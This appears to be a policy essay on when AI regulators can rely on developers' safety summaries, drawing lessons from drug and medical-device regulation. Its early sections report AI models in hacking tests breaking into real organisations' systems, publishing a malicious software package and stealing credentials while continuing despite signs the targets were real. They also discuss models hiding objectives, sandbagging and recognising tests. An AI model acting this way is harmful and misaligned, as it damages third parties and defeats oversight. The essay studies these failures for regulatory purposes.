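METR (2026) writes in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a key field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the published evidence for it was inadequate. A regulator could have found half of the problem by comparing the report with the system card.

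In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging the people it works for was very low, but noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also rejected the argument that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for that model's good record to apply to it. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of whether Opus 4.6 can complete a hidden side task without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. Although this error was on the cautious side, METR took it as a reason to expect undiscovered errors in other experiments.

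For an earlier review, METR (2025) asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions its safety argument depended on. METR couldn't publish the answers. The AI Office could use the same method in a request for information, and a developer that gave false confirmations would risk a fine.

Outside reviewers can also end up with evidence they can't pass on. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its internal AI research as significantly faster because of AI assistance but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR saw a private version of the report and a good deal of other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's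 early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The public therefore has a second, more independent summary but still can't check the most important evidence.

The August report also revealed that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. No test of a model could have uncovered this. A system card can describe a filter accurately while some of the company's own traffic bypasses it.

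### The 141,006 test runs

Logs made the biggest difference in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched its own records for hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that come with released products, but had their usual safety training.

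Four of the six runs came from one test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for Python code. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, including a scanner at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

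None of this had appeared in Anthropic's published reports, because Anthropic didn't know about it. The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress (2026) wrote to Anthropic, objecting that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

Spot checks would probably have missed it too. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had little more than a 1% chance of including one. That rate is also weak evidence of how a model behaves once it has an open connection and a tempting target. When Anthropic (2026) later tested its models in a simulated hacking task based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of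 the time.

Anthropic's July account was incomplete. While collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, the company found a set that its first search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing its task, and that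 Anthropic should not have relied on the model's stated beliefs. In July Anthropic had also presented the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but that decision may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most reruns.

The company also wrote that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. That is probably the most important sentence in the account for a regulator, because a system card from before the incidents could have been entirely accurate and still have given no warning.

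### Claims that no test of behaviour can settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better reporting can't solve this problem, because no test of behaviour, however good, can establish that a model has no hidden objectives, that it won't take steps towards escaping human control, or that its catastrophic abilities stay within bounds. A model that conceals a hidden objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. More runs don't help, because both models would pass them all. Thirty thousand clean runs put an upper bound only on how often the model misbehaves under test conditions.

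One study compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators usually get. For each of the seven it examined most closely, this access was not enough to check everything the rules assume.

They overstate what governments demand, though. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and to assess and mitigate the risks, which is some way short of requiring proof that a hidden objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer may satisfy the letter of a law with documents and internal reviews. They also checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text. Their argument works better as a limit on what a regulator should conclude from test results, and it affects some claims far more than others:

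| Claim | Does it survive the argument? |
|---|---|
| The model can do this dangerous thing | Yes. One genuine success is enough. |
| The model fails less than 1% of the time in these conditions | Yes, for those conditions and with enough independent attempts. |
| The model can't do this dangerous thing | Partly. It depends on elicitation and on whether the model could be underperforming. |
| The model has no hidden objective | No. |
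| Staff review every alert | The argument doesn't apply. The evidence is in the company's records. |

The third claim is the hardest to judge. A model with something to hide leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide only if it conceals everything perfectly. If it sometimes fails to recognise a test or reveals its plan in its reasoning, testers will occasionally catch it, so a clean result is some evidence that a model has nothing to hide. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the model can conceal things, which testers can partly measure. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals, and OpenAI doubted that it would reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. The same clean result will therefore probably be weaker evidence for each new generation of models.

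Experience after release can make up for some of this, as it did for METR with Opus 4.6. But it comes too late to inform the decision whether to release a model, and it provides little evidence about an ability that a model has a reason to hide.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot that would add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They cite work in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each deceptive answer caught. Seth and Sankarapu concede that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

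Anthropic's work on the Mythos 5 incident supports this. Although the company had full access to the model, its analysis of the model's internals only "weakly suggested" that what the model wrote might not match its internal state. The reruns with edited evidence, which tested the model's behaviour, produced a clearer result. Anthropic has published the transcript so that others can build on its analysis, but an outsider would also need access to Mythos 5 to repeat the reruns.

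## How drug and device regulators choose between summaries and raw data

Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products, and for decades regulators have had to decide whether to believe the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects the data on every patient in a trial and re-analyses it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, has mainly read the companies' own reports, but has been testing the FDA's approach since 2022.

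### Two ways to review a trial

A drug trial produces layers of records, much as an AI test does. Doctors fill in a case report form for each patient, noting symptoms, doses and side effects at every visit. The company turns the forms into a dataset, analyses it and writes a clinical study report, which includes the trial plan, called the protocol, and can run to thousands of pages. It then condenses the report into summaries for regulators and, if it chooses, an article in a medical journal.

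The FDA gets both the company's trial report and the dataset behind it. For trials that began after 17 December 2016, companies must submit the dataset in a standard electronic format, so FDA statisticians can run their own code on it. They usually repeat the company's main analysis and then vary it, for example by counting dropouts as treatment failures. Inspectors also visit some of the trial hospitals and compare the dataset with the patients' records.

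Companies applying to EMA send summaries, or patient data as PDF listings that reviewers can read but can't easily run calculations on, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. EU law already lets EMA's scientific committee request patient-level data, and the company must answer fully and promptly, according to EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025). FDA has similar powers, but its reviewers start with the data, while EMA's must first decide that an application gives them a reason to ask for it. The AI Office is in the same position as EMA.

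### EMA's pilot

In September 2022 EMA began a pilot in which companies can volunteer patient-level data with their applications. National assessors, EMA staff or the Danish medicines agency analyse the data. The company has no say in the choice of analyses, but EMA shows it the method and the results so that it can respond. Once a company has signed up for a particular application, it can't withdraw except in cases of force majeure, even if an analysis is going badly.

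EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, an interim report, covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Of the participants surveyed, 83% saw some added value for the assessment, such as a better understanding of the dossier or fewer questions for the company, and 93% saw some for choosing which hospitals to inspect. These are the opinions of people who had volunteered for the pilot, and the report doesn't give the number of decisions that the data changed.

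Participants in EMA's pilot thought statistical re-analysis was most useful for complex applications and for medicines whose benefits only arguably outweigh their risks. EMA therefore suggested simple descriptive analyses for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) adds that a company's failure to cooperate is another reason for deeper analysis. The pilot also showed that European agencies need more statistical programmers and biostatisticians, although EMA found no evidence that the extra work impaired assessments.

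By December 2025 EMA had selected thirteen applications for the pilot, which remains open, and its *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026) calls the pilot successful. Thirteen is few for more than three years, given that EMA recommended 114 medicines for approval in 2024. EMA had planned a final report for late 2025, but the January 2026 document still refers readers to the interim one.

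EU law is moving towards the American model. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, the European Parliament gave its final approval to new medicines rules in November 2026, and they should apply from 2028. The compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026) requires companies to back up their test results with detailed summaries and "supportive raw data". For medicines that a single country approves, the national authority may demand the raw data "where appropriate", which sounds like a case-by-case decision. A companion regulation covers EMA's procedure.

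### What the deeper evidence changed

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues compared two of these layers for antidepressants. They collected the FDA's reviews of 12 drugs approved between 1987 and 2004, then looked for each trial in the medical journals. The FDA knew of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients. It considered 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and three were published as not positive. A doctor who read the journals would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful.

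Each antidepressant beat placebo in the FDA's data, but the journals overstated the average effect by 32%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the effect in the FDA's data is 10% smaller than in the journals for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. A regulator relying on the journals would have correctly concluded that the drugs worked but overestimated how well, and it couldn't have corrected the error by reducing every drug's effect by the same percentage.

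*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including Turner's 74, and identifies ten negative trials that were published as positive. The articles on those ten trials left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one that looked better. Readers could discover this only from the FDA's reviews, because the FDA had judged each trial against its protocol.

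Turner's team worked from the FDA's written reviews and needed no patient-level data. Unlike the journals, the FDA had a complete list of trials and knew in advance which outcome was supposed to count. Its public files had gaps, though. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used FDA reviews of six antidepressants, obtained under freedom-of-information law, and found no average results for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer drugs and found that the bias was smaller but still present.

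The case of Tamiflu (oseltamivir), Roche's influenza drug, shows what full study reports can add. In 2006 Cochrane, a network of researchers that pools the results of medical trials, concluded that the drug reduced complications such as pneumonia. It relied on a company-funded analysis of ten trials, eight of which had never been published in full. Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed this out in 2009, but the Cochrane team did not get the full study reports from Roche until 2013. By then governments had stockpiled the drug, and Britain alone had spent more than £400 million.

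Tom Jefferson and colleagues published the new review in 2014, using the study reports of 20 oseltamivir (Tamiflu) trials with 9,623 participants and disregarding the journal articles. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions, but more nausea and vomiting. The drug appeared to reduce pneumonia in trials that accepted unverified reports of the illness, but not in those that used a detailed diagnostic form. The FDA had reviewed the trials itself, and Tamiflu's American label already said that the drug hadn't been shown to prevent such complications.

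Then a group led by Joanna Dobson analysed more detailed evidence, the individual data of 4,328 patients, and reached a conclusion more favourable to the drug. The group, whose funding came indirectly from Roche, reported in *The Lancet* in 2015 that among patients with confirmed influenza, 0.6% of those on the drug went to hospital, against 1.7% on placebo. Much of the disagreement with the Cochrane team is about whom to count. The Cochrane team analysed everyone who had joined the trials, partly because it suspected that the drug affects the antibody test for infection, which would make the infected groups hard to compare. More data didn't settle whom to count, but it let outsiders see that the two groups disagreed about this. The dispute resembles the one over whether to count refusals as correct answers in an AI biology test.

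In the third case, the researchers had access to the case report forms. Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents in the 1990s. The 2001 article, which the manufacturer had sponsored, called the drug generally well tolerated and effective. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues re-analysed the trial for the *BMJ* in 2015, following the original protocol, and found that paroxetine was no better than placebo on the main outcomes. They also counted 11 patients with suicidal or self-harming behaviour among the 93 on the drug, while the article had reported five.

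Part of that difference came from how the trial labelled side effects. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes how antidepressant trials recorded suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts under headings such as "emotional lability". Re-analysing data coded this way repeats the error, so Le Noury's team had to go back to the case report forms. GlaxoSmithKline, which by then owned the drug, let them read the forms only through a remote connection, one page at a time. They spent about 1,000 hours on a third of the forms and found side effects that were missing from the study report.

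For an AI regulator, the closest equivalents to case report forms and codes such as "emotional lability" are transcripts and the grader's labels. If a grading model marks an attempt to deceive as a formatting error, re-analysing a spreadsheet of scores will not reveal the mistake. Reading every transcript is impractical, as reading every form was. Le Noury's team concentrated on patients who had left the trial early and those already known to have been suicidal, which is a better way to find problems than a random sample.

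### When the FDA accepts foreign trials

Many drug trials take place abroad, and a US regulation, 21 CFR 314.106, sets three conditions for approving a drug on foreign data alone. The data must apply to the US population and US medical practice, investigators of recognised competence must have run the studies, and the FDA must either accept the data as valid without an on-site inspection or be able to check them through an inspection or other appropriate means. An application that fails any of these conditions can't be approved on the foreign data alone, although the FDA says it applies the policy flexibly, depending on the drug and the data.

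The last condition lets the FDA choose whether to inspect. If the FDA thinks it needs an inspection and can't verify the data, the application fails, so a company can't benefit from being out of the FDA's reach.

In February 2022, the FDA consulted its cancer advisers about sintilimab, an immunotherapy for lung cancer that Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent wanted to sell in the United States. Their main trial had 397 patients, all in China. Adding the drug to chemotherapy had lengthened the typical time before the cancer progressed from 5.0 months to 8.9. The advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run more trials to show that the results applied to American patients before the FDA decided, and in March the FDA turned the application down.

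The FDA objected that a trial in one country didn't reflect the diversity of American patients, and that the control group had received chemotherapy alone, when American patients were already getting a rival immunotherapy with it. The trial also measured time to progression, while the rival had been shown to extend life. These objections would have applied even if the data were accurate, so re-analysing the dataset would not have resolved them.

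A developer's safety test can fail in the same way. The score may be genuine but come from conditions unlike those in which Europeans will use the model. A test of refusals in English, for example, might show little about how the model handles the same requests in Hungarian. More transcripts from the English test wouldn't help, so a regulator would need a new test in Hungarian.

The FDA can be flexible, though. In October 2023 it approved another Chinese immunotherapy, toripalimab, for a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States, on the basis of trials in Asia. American patients had no approved immunotherapy for that cancer, so the FDA had no better treatment to require as a comparison. The approval came ten months after the FDA's target date because the agency waited to inspect the factory in China, which pandemic travel restrictions had kept its inspectors from visiting.

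### Relying on another regulator

No agency can re-analyse everything, and many countries have only a handful of reviewers. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices* (2021) defines reliance as taking another authority's assessment into account, and giving it significant weight, in reaching one's own decision. The relying authority stays independent, responsible and accountable. The WHO distinguishes this from recognition, in which an authority accepts another's decision because evidence shows that meeting the other's requirements is enough to meet its own.

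A regulator that relies on a foreign agency's decision has to know that the product is the same one, made to the same specification, and should be able to read the agency's assessment as well as its decision. The foreign agency must be competent and open about its reasons. The regulator also needs a legal basis for relying on foreign work, and should apply it consistently instead of picking whichever foreign decision suits it.

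The WHO leaves responsibility with each country's own regulator partly for practical reasons. A medicine that is worth its side effects in one country may not be in another that has less of the disease or lacks the laboratories to monitor patients. Citizens also can't vote out a foreign government or take it to their own courts if its regulator makes a mistake. Britain's recognition procedure, which began in January 2024, relies heavily on foreign approvals but leaves the final decision with the British regulator. Companies can apply using an approval from the EU, the United States, Japan or several others, and the regulator aims to decide in 60 or 110 days, depending on the case.

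Reliance also spreads errors. If one regulator misses a problem and ten agencies rely on its assessment, all ten miss it too. The same could happen when AI security institutes use each other's tests.

### AI medical devices

Regulators already review AI-enabled medical devices before sale. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 of them by early 2025, most for reading medical images. The amount of evidence a reviewer sees depends mainly on the device's risk and much less on the maker's location.

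| Route | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| FDA 510(k) clearance, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale | FDA | Test reports and results, usually without the patient data behind them |
| FDA premarket approval, for the riskiest devices | FDA | Full study reports, with tabulated data on every patient |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Notified body, a private certifier that a member state has designated | The maker's technical file for every device in the top risk class and for a sample in lower ones; audits of the maker's sites |
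| EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, for AI in medical devices | Notified body | Training, validation and test data; the trained model itself if other means prove insufficient |

The AI Act's rules in the last row don't apply yet, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed that they not apply directly to medical devices.

Nearly all AI devices in the United States have taken the 510(k) route, so the FDA usually decides based on the maker's reports. It can ask for more, and in draft guidance from January 2025 it asks makers to describe where their test data came from and how the device performs for different groups of patients. The public sees much less. Eric Wu and colleagues, in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), examined the public summaries of 130 devices. The summaries for 93 of them reported no testing at more than one site, and 126 had been tested only on past data. The FDA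 may have seen more, but hospitals and foreign regulators have only the summaries to go on, and image-reading models often do worse on scans from a hospital they weren't trained on.

When a device maker seeks premarket approval on foreign data alone, the FDA applies the same three conditions as for drugs. A foreign maker must also appoint an agent in the United States to answer questions and help schedule inspections. In the EU, it needs an authorised representative, who shares liability for defective devices if the maker has broken its obligations and so has a reason to check the file carefully. The AI Act puts no such liability on the representative of a general-purpose model's developer. Notified bodies also audit makers abroad, sometimes unannounced. A maker lets the auditors in because it can't sell the device without a certificate.

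### Where AI safety tests differ

The biggest difference between the two fields is probably that drugs need approval before they can be sold. The FDA receives patient-level data because a company loses money every day that a missing dataset delays approval. An AI developer can release its model before the regulator is satisfied, and then benefits from delay. The AI Office would therefore not gain the FDA's leverage by copying its list of required documents.

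AI safety tests also mostly lack registered protocols. A drug company running a trial in the United States files the protocol with the FDA before it enrols anyone. AI developers publish some danger thresholds in advance, but a test's design, number of runs and scoring rule usually become known only with the result, if at all. A regulator reading a system card therefore can't tell how many tests the developer ran and left out, just as a doctor reading journals in the 1990s couldn't tell how many drug trials had gone unpublished. Antidepressant research suggests that a complete, dated list of tests would be as useful as a large set of transcripts. The list could be kept confidential, as the FDA does with protocols.

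An AI model's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so they are more uniform than a batch of pills, but the filters, instructions and tools around them can change weekly. A drug company that alters a medicine after approval generally has to notify the regulator or ask permission. Device regulators use a compromise for AI, which American law has allowed since December 2022. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable, and the FDA approves the plan with the device. Developers of general-purpose models could write similar plans for their safeguards, though it would be harder to list the changes in advance.

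FDA inspectors can compare a company's dataset with records the company doesn't control, because a clinical trial's original records sit in hospitals, with doctors who have legal duties of their own. Even if the AI Office could enter a developer's offices, it could only compare the developer's files with each other, unless outside evaluators had run the tests.

Patients who know they are getting the real drug tend to report feeling better, so trials hide who gets it. AI testers have no equally reliable way to keep a model from recognising that it is being tested.

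The FDA examines datasets partly because it can't recruit another 400 patients to check a result, but an AI regulator with access to a model can often rerun a biology questionnaire in an afternoon, with its own questions and grader. Access to the model may therefore be more useful than the developer's raw data for checking claims about what the model can do. Claims about past incidents or the company's own conduct can't be checked this way, so the regulator needs the records, just as Le Noury's team needed the forms.

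## Deciding whether a summary is enough

Even the FDA, which collects the data on every patient, sometimes decides from a summary. A 2016 law allows this when a company seeks approval for a further use of an approved drug, provided that existing data show the drug is safe and the company still submits everything behind the summary. According to the FDA's *Report of Summary Level Review Under Section 3031 of 21st Century Cures*, the agency approved 1,160 applications for further uses from 2020 to 2024 and relied on summaries for 25 of them, only one in 2024. Those reviews were on average about one to four months faster, probably in part because the applications were simpler.

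An AI regulator reviewing a new model usually has neither a safety record nor the underlying data, and no law lists the conditions under which it may still rely on the developer's summary. Some of the conditions below come from existing rules or from practice in other fields, and others are based on reasoning alone.

### Conditions for relying on a summary

For a summary to be enough, the possible harm should be limited or reversible. If a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund policy, the shop can pay the customer, so the harm can be undone even if the regulator was wrong to believe the developer. EU rules partly support this condition. The Code of Practice's safety chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, makes the required scrutiny proportionate to the risk and treats difficulty of reversal as one mark of a systemic risk. The conclusion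 that a summary is enough when the risk is small is an inference from these provisions. Reversibility also depends on how the developer distributes the model, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

The report should give enough detail for a competent outsider to rerun the test, as scientists have long expected of each other. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that every model report include a standard summary of the version tested, the access evaluators had, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then check the evaluation against its own standard without commissioning another. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile", even if it is true, when no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions or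 when the evidence is of a kind that couldn't support the claim.

Before a regulator relies on a summary, someone independent should have reached the same conclusion from their own evidence. The Code requires signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had only three days with Astra.

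An outside endorsement can add very little, though. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Audits at the lowest level take from a few weeks to a few months, and the auditors rely mainly on API access and largely accept the company's statements. If an auditor repeats the developer's description of its own monitoring, the regulator still has only one source. Two California laws of September 2026 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register and to have no interests that would impair their objectivity. Developers don't have to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

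False statements should be likely to come to light, and expensive for the developer when they do. Besides the EU's fines, California law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that make materially false statements about their compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The rule covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If one false statement in ten came to light, the expected penalty for each would be at most $100,000.

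The chance of detecting a false claim depends heavily on whether outsiders can test it. Workado, an American company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found 53% accuracy, close to chance, because the company had trained the model only on academic writing. The final FTC order forbids accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. Anyone could have found the problem by testing the detector on blog posts. Outsiders can't run a similar test to check whether a developer's staff read the alerts from a monitoring system, so detection there depends mostly on insiders. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel.

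The model on sale should be the one the developer tested. This condition is borrowed from drug regulators, who insist on it before relying on a foreign approval. The Code requires developers to describe the versions they sell, and to finish a new risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the old one, but a description doesn't prove that the product matches the tested model. At their second level of assurance, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical signatures of the tested model and compare them with the product. A regulator could do a simple version of this from an ordinary paid account, by sending the product the same prompts the testers used and comparing the answers. The filters need a separate check, because a developer can loosen them without changing the model.

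Finally, the regulator should keep the right to examine the underlying evidence later. The AI Act gives the AI Office this right, but that right is useless if the developer has deleted the records. CyberScoop reports that Workado must store all its test data for future review and accept continuing government monitoring. The Code requires developers to keep incident records for at least five years. When a regulator accepts a summary, it should tell the developer in writing which transcripts and logs to keep.

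A regulator can do without one or two of these conditions if the potential harm is small. But if the harm could be severe and irreversible, a summary is not enough even when all the other conditions are met, because a right to inspect the evidence later is of little use once the damage is done.

### When to demand the underlying evidence

An incident is the clearest reason to ask for the underlying evidence. Under the Code, a developer must update its model report after a serious incident or near miss that materially undermines its case for accepting the risk, even if the incident involved only a similar model. A regulator should also question rival developers, since Anthropic searched its own logs only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents and safeguards from both companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic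 and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency also plans to subpoena outside organisations. This makes sense because partners and victims have records that the developer can't edit.

Regulators should also ask for more than a summary when two sources contradict each other, as OpenAI's and UK AISI's results for Astra did. They should first request the test conditions, and then the transcripts only if the conditions don't explain the difference. This recommendation is an inference, although the Workado case began with the same kind of mismatch.

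When the harm could be severe and irreversible, the regulator shouldn't wait for something to go wrong. The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Regulators could reasonably use the same list.

A model that crosses an ability threshold needs new evidence because the old evidence was about a weaker model. If it is unclear whether a model has crossed, as with Astra, whose biology score depended on how OpenAI counted refusals, a regulator should treat it as having crossed. Regulators should be somewhat wary of the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. To qualify, a model must score about the same as or lower than a "safe reference model" on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference likely to raise the risk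 materially. The developer usually runs the benchmarks itself. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code appeared and never had the full assessment, as long as nothing else suggests that its risks are unacceptable. METR rejected an argument of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Office should ask for the benchmark results whenever a developer uses the exemption, which is a small request.

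Some claims rest on facts that only the company knows, such as how it uses a model internally. Charnock and colleagues designed their list of disclosures about internal use for confidential reports to regulators as well as for system cards. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors confirm that a company controls its flagship product well but miss a riskier research model or a special version made for a customer. Re-testing the flagship can't reveal those other models, so the regulator needs a list of the company's models and the records of their use.

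The Code puts a duty on the developer for the incident and threshold triggers, but no rule obliges a regulator to ask for more. The triggers also cover more situations than the legal test of "insufficient" information, which the AI Office has to meet only before it evaluates a model for compliance.

### A worked example

A small calculation helps a regulator decide how much checking is worth paying for, which the triggers don't cover. Every input is assumed, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

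| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a new model has a serious hazard | 5% |
| Chance that the developer of a safe model reports it as safe | 95% |
| Chance that the developer of a hazardous model reports it as safe | 60% |
| Chance that a review of the underlying evidence misses a hazard | 10% |
| Chance that the review wrongly flags a safe model | 5% |
| Cost of a review | 4 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 20 |
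| Cost of a hazard that the review catches | 0 |

If 500 of 10,000 models are hazardous, and developers report 300 of those as safe along with 9,025 of the 9,500 safe ones, then a model reported as safe has a 300 in 9,325 chance of being hazardous, or 3.2%. The risk before reading the summary was 5%, so a reassuring summary lowers it by little more than a third.

Now suppose the regulator reviews the evidence for all 9,325. The reviewers clear 30 of the hazardous models and about 8,574 of the safe ones, so a clean review brings the chance of a hazard down to 0.35%. The reviews cost 37,300 and the 451 false alarms cost 9,025, which makes 46,325 in total. They catch 270 hazards, at a cost of about 172 each. Review therefore pays if the loss from a hazard is more than about 172. In symbols, if p is the chance of a hazard after reading the summary and L is the loss, review pays when

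0.9 × p × L > 4 + 0.05 × (1 − p) × 20

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level costs $1 million or more. If a review costs $400,000, each unit is $100,000 and the break-even loss is about $17 million. But an audit at the lowest level might well miss more than 10% of hazards, which would raise the break-even loss.

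The answer changes a great deal with the reliability of the summary:

| Assumed chance that the developer of a hazardous model reports it as safe | Chance of a hazard after a reassuring summary | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.0% | 110 |
| 60% | 3.2% | 172 |
| 20% | 1.1% | 506 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 2,010 |

The summary in the top row is worthless because developers report 95% of both safe and unsafe models as safe. The break-even loss is 110 in that row and only 172 in the original example, so summaries have to be much better before they can save a regulator a lot of work. At $100,000 a unit, a hazard that would cost a billion dollars justifies a review in every row.

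The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, which might not be true. A hazardous model that recognises tests could pass both the developer's and the reviewers', and a reviewer who reruns the developer's test repeats its flaws. If reviewers missed half of the hazards the developer had missed, a clean review would leave a 1.7% chance of a hazard, and the break-even loss would rise to about 309. Reviewers should therefore run checks that the developer didn't.

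A review is also worth nothing if the regulator would do the same thing whatever it found. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which is about when AI agents should verify stored information before using it, proves this for any fixed action. Averaged over the possible results, the expected loss is the same after a check as before it, so the check only adds its own cost. In the example, reviewers flag about 721 models, of which 37% are hazardous. The weighted average of that rate and the 0.35% among the cleared models is 3.2%, the same as before the review. The gain comes entirely from stopping or fixing the flagged models.

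Checking is worth most when the decision is close. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), an engineering paper (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"), calculated the value of verifying a model's predictions for several kinds of damage. The value was highest for lack of penetration, a welding flaw, because the options for dealing with it had similar expected costs, so a little more certainty could change the choice.

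### Three cases

A retailer's customer-service chatbot comes closest to meeting all the conditions. The usual harm is a wrong price or a wasted hour, and officials can re-test the chatbot by posing as customers, which also ensures that they test the product on sale. *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that from January 2027, large companies in California must offer customers a human on request and make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or else let them book an appointment within one business day. Officials can check this by asking for a human and timing the response. The company's summary is enough until complaints contradict it. The chatbot may well run on a general-purpose model with worrying skills in biology or hacking, but that is a matter for the model's developer.

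A tool that reads scans for cancer can do irreversible harm, but its claims are fairly easy to check because doctors eventually learn which patients had cancer. The published summary usually isn't enough, since a tool that works in one hospital may do worse in another. The regulator needs results for each hospital and patient group, and preferably a re-test on local scans. If the tool really detects 95% of cancers, testing it on scans from 200 local patients with cancer would measure that rate to within about three percentage points.

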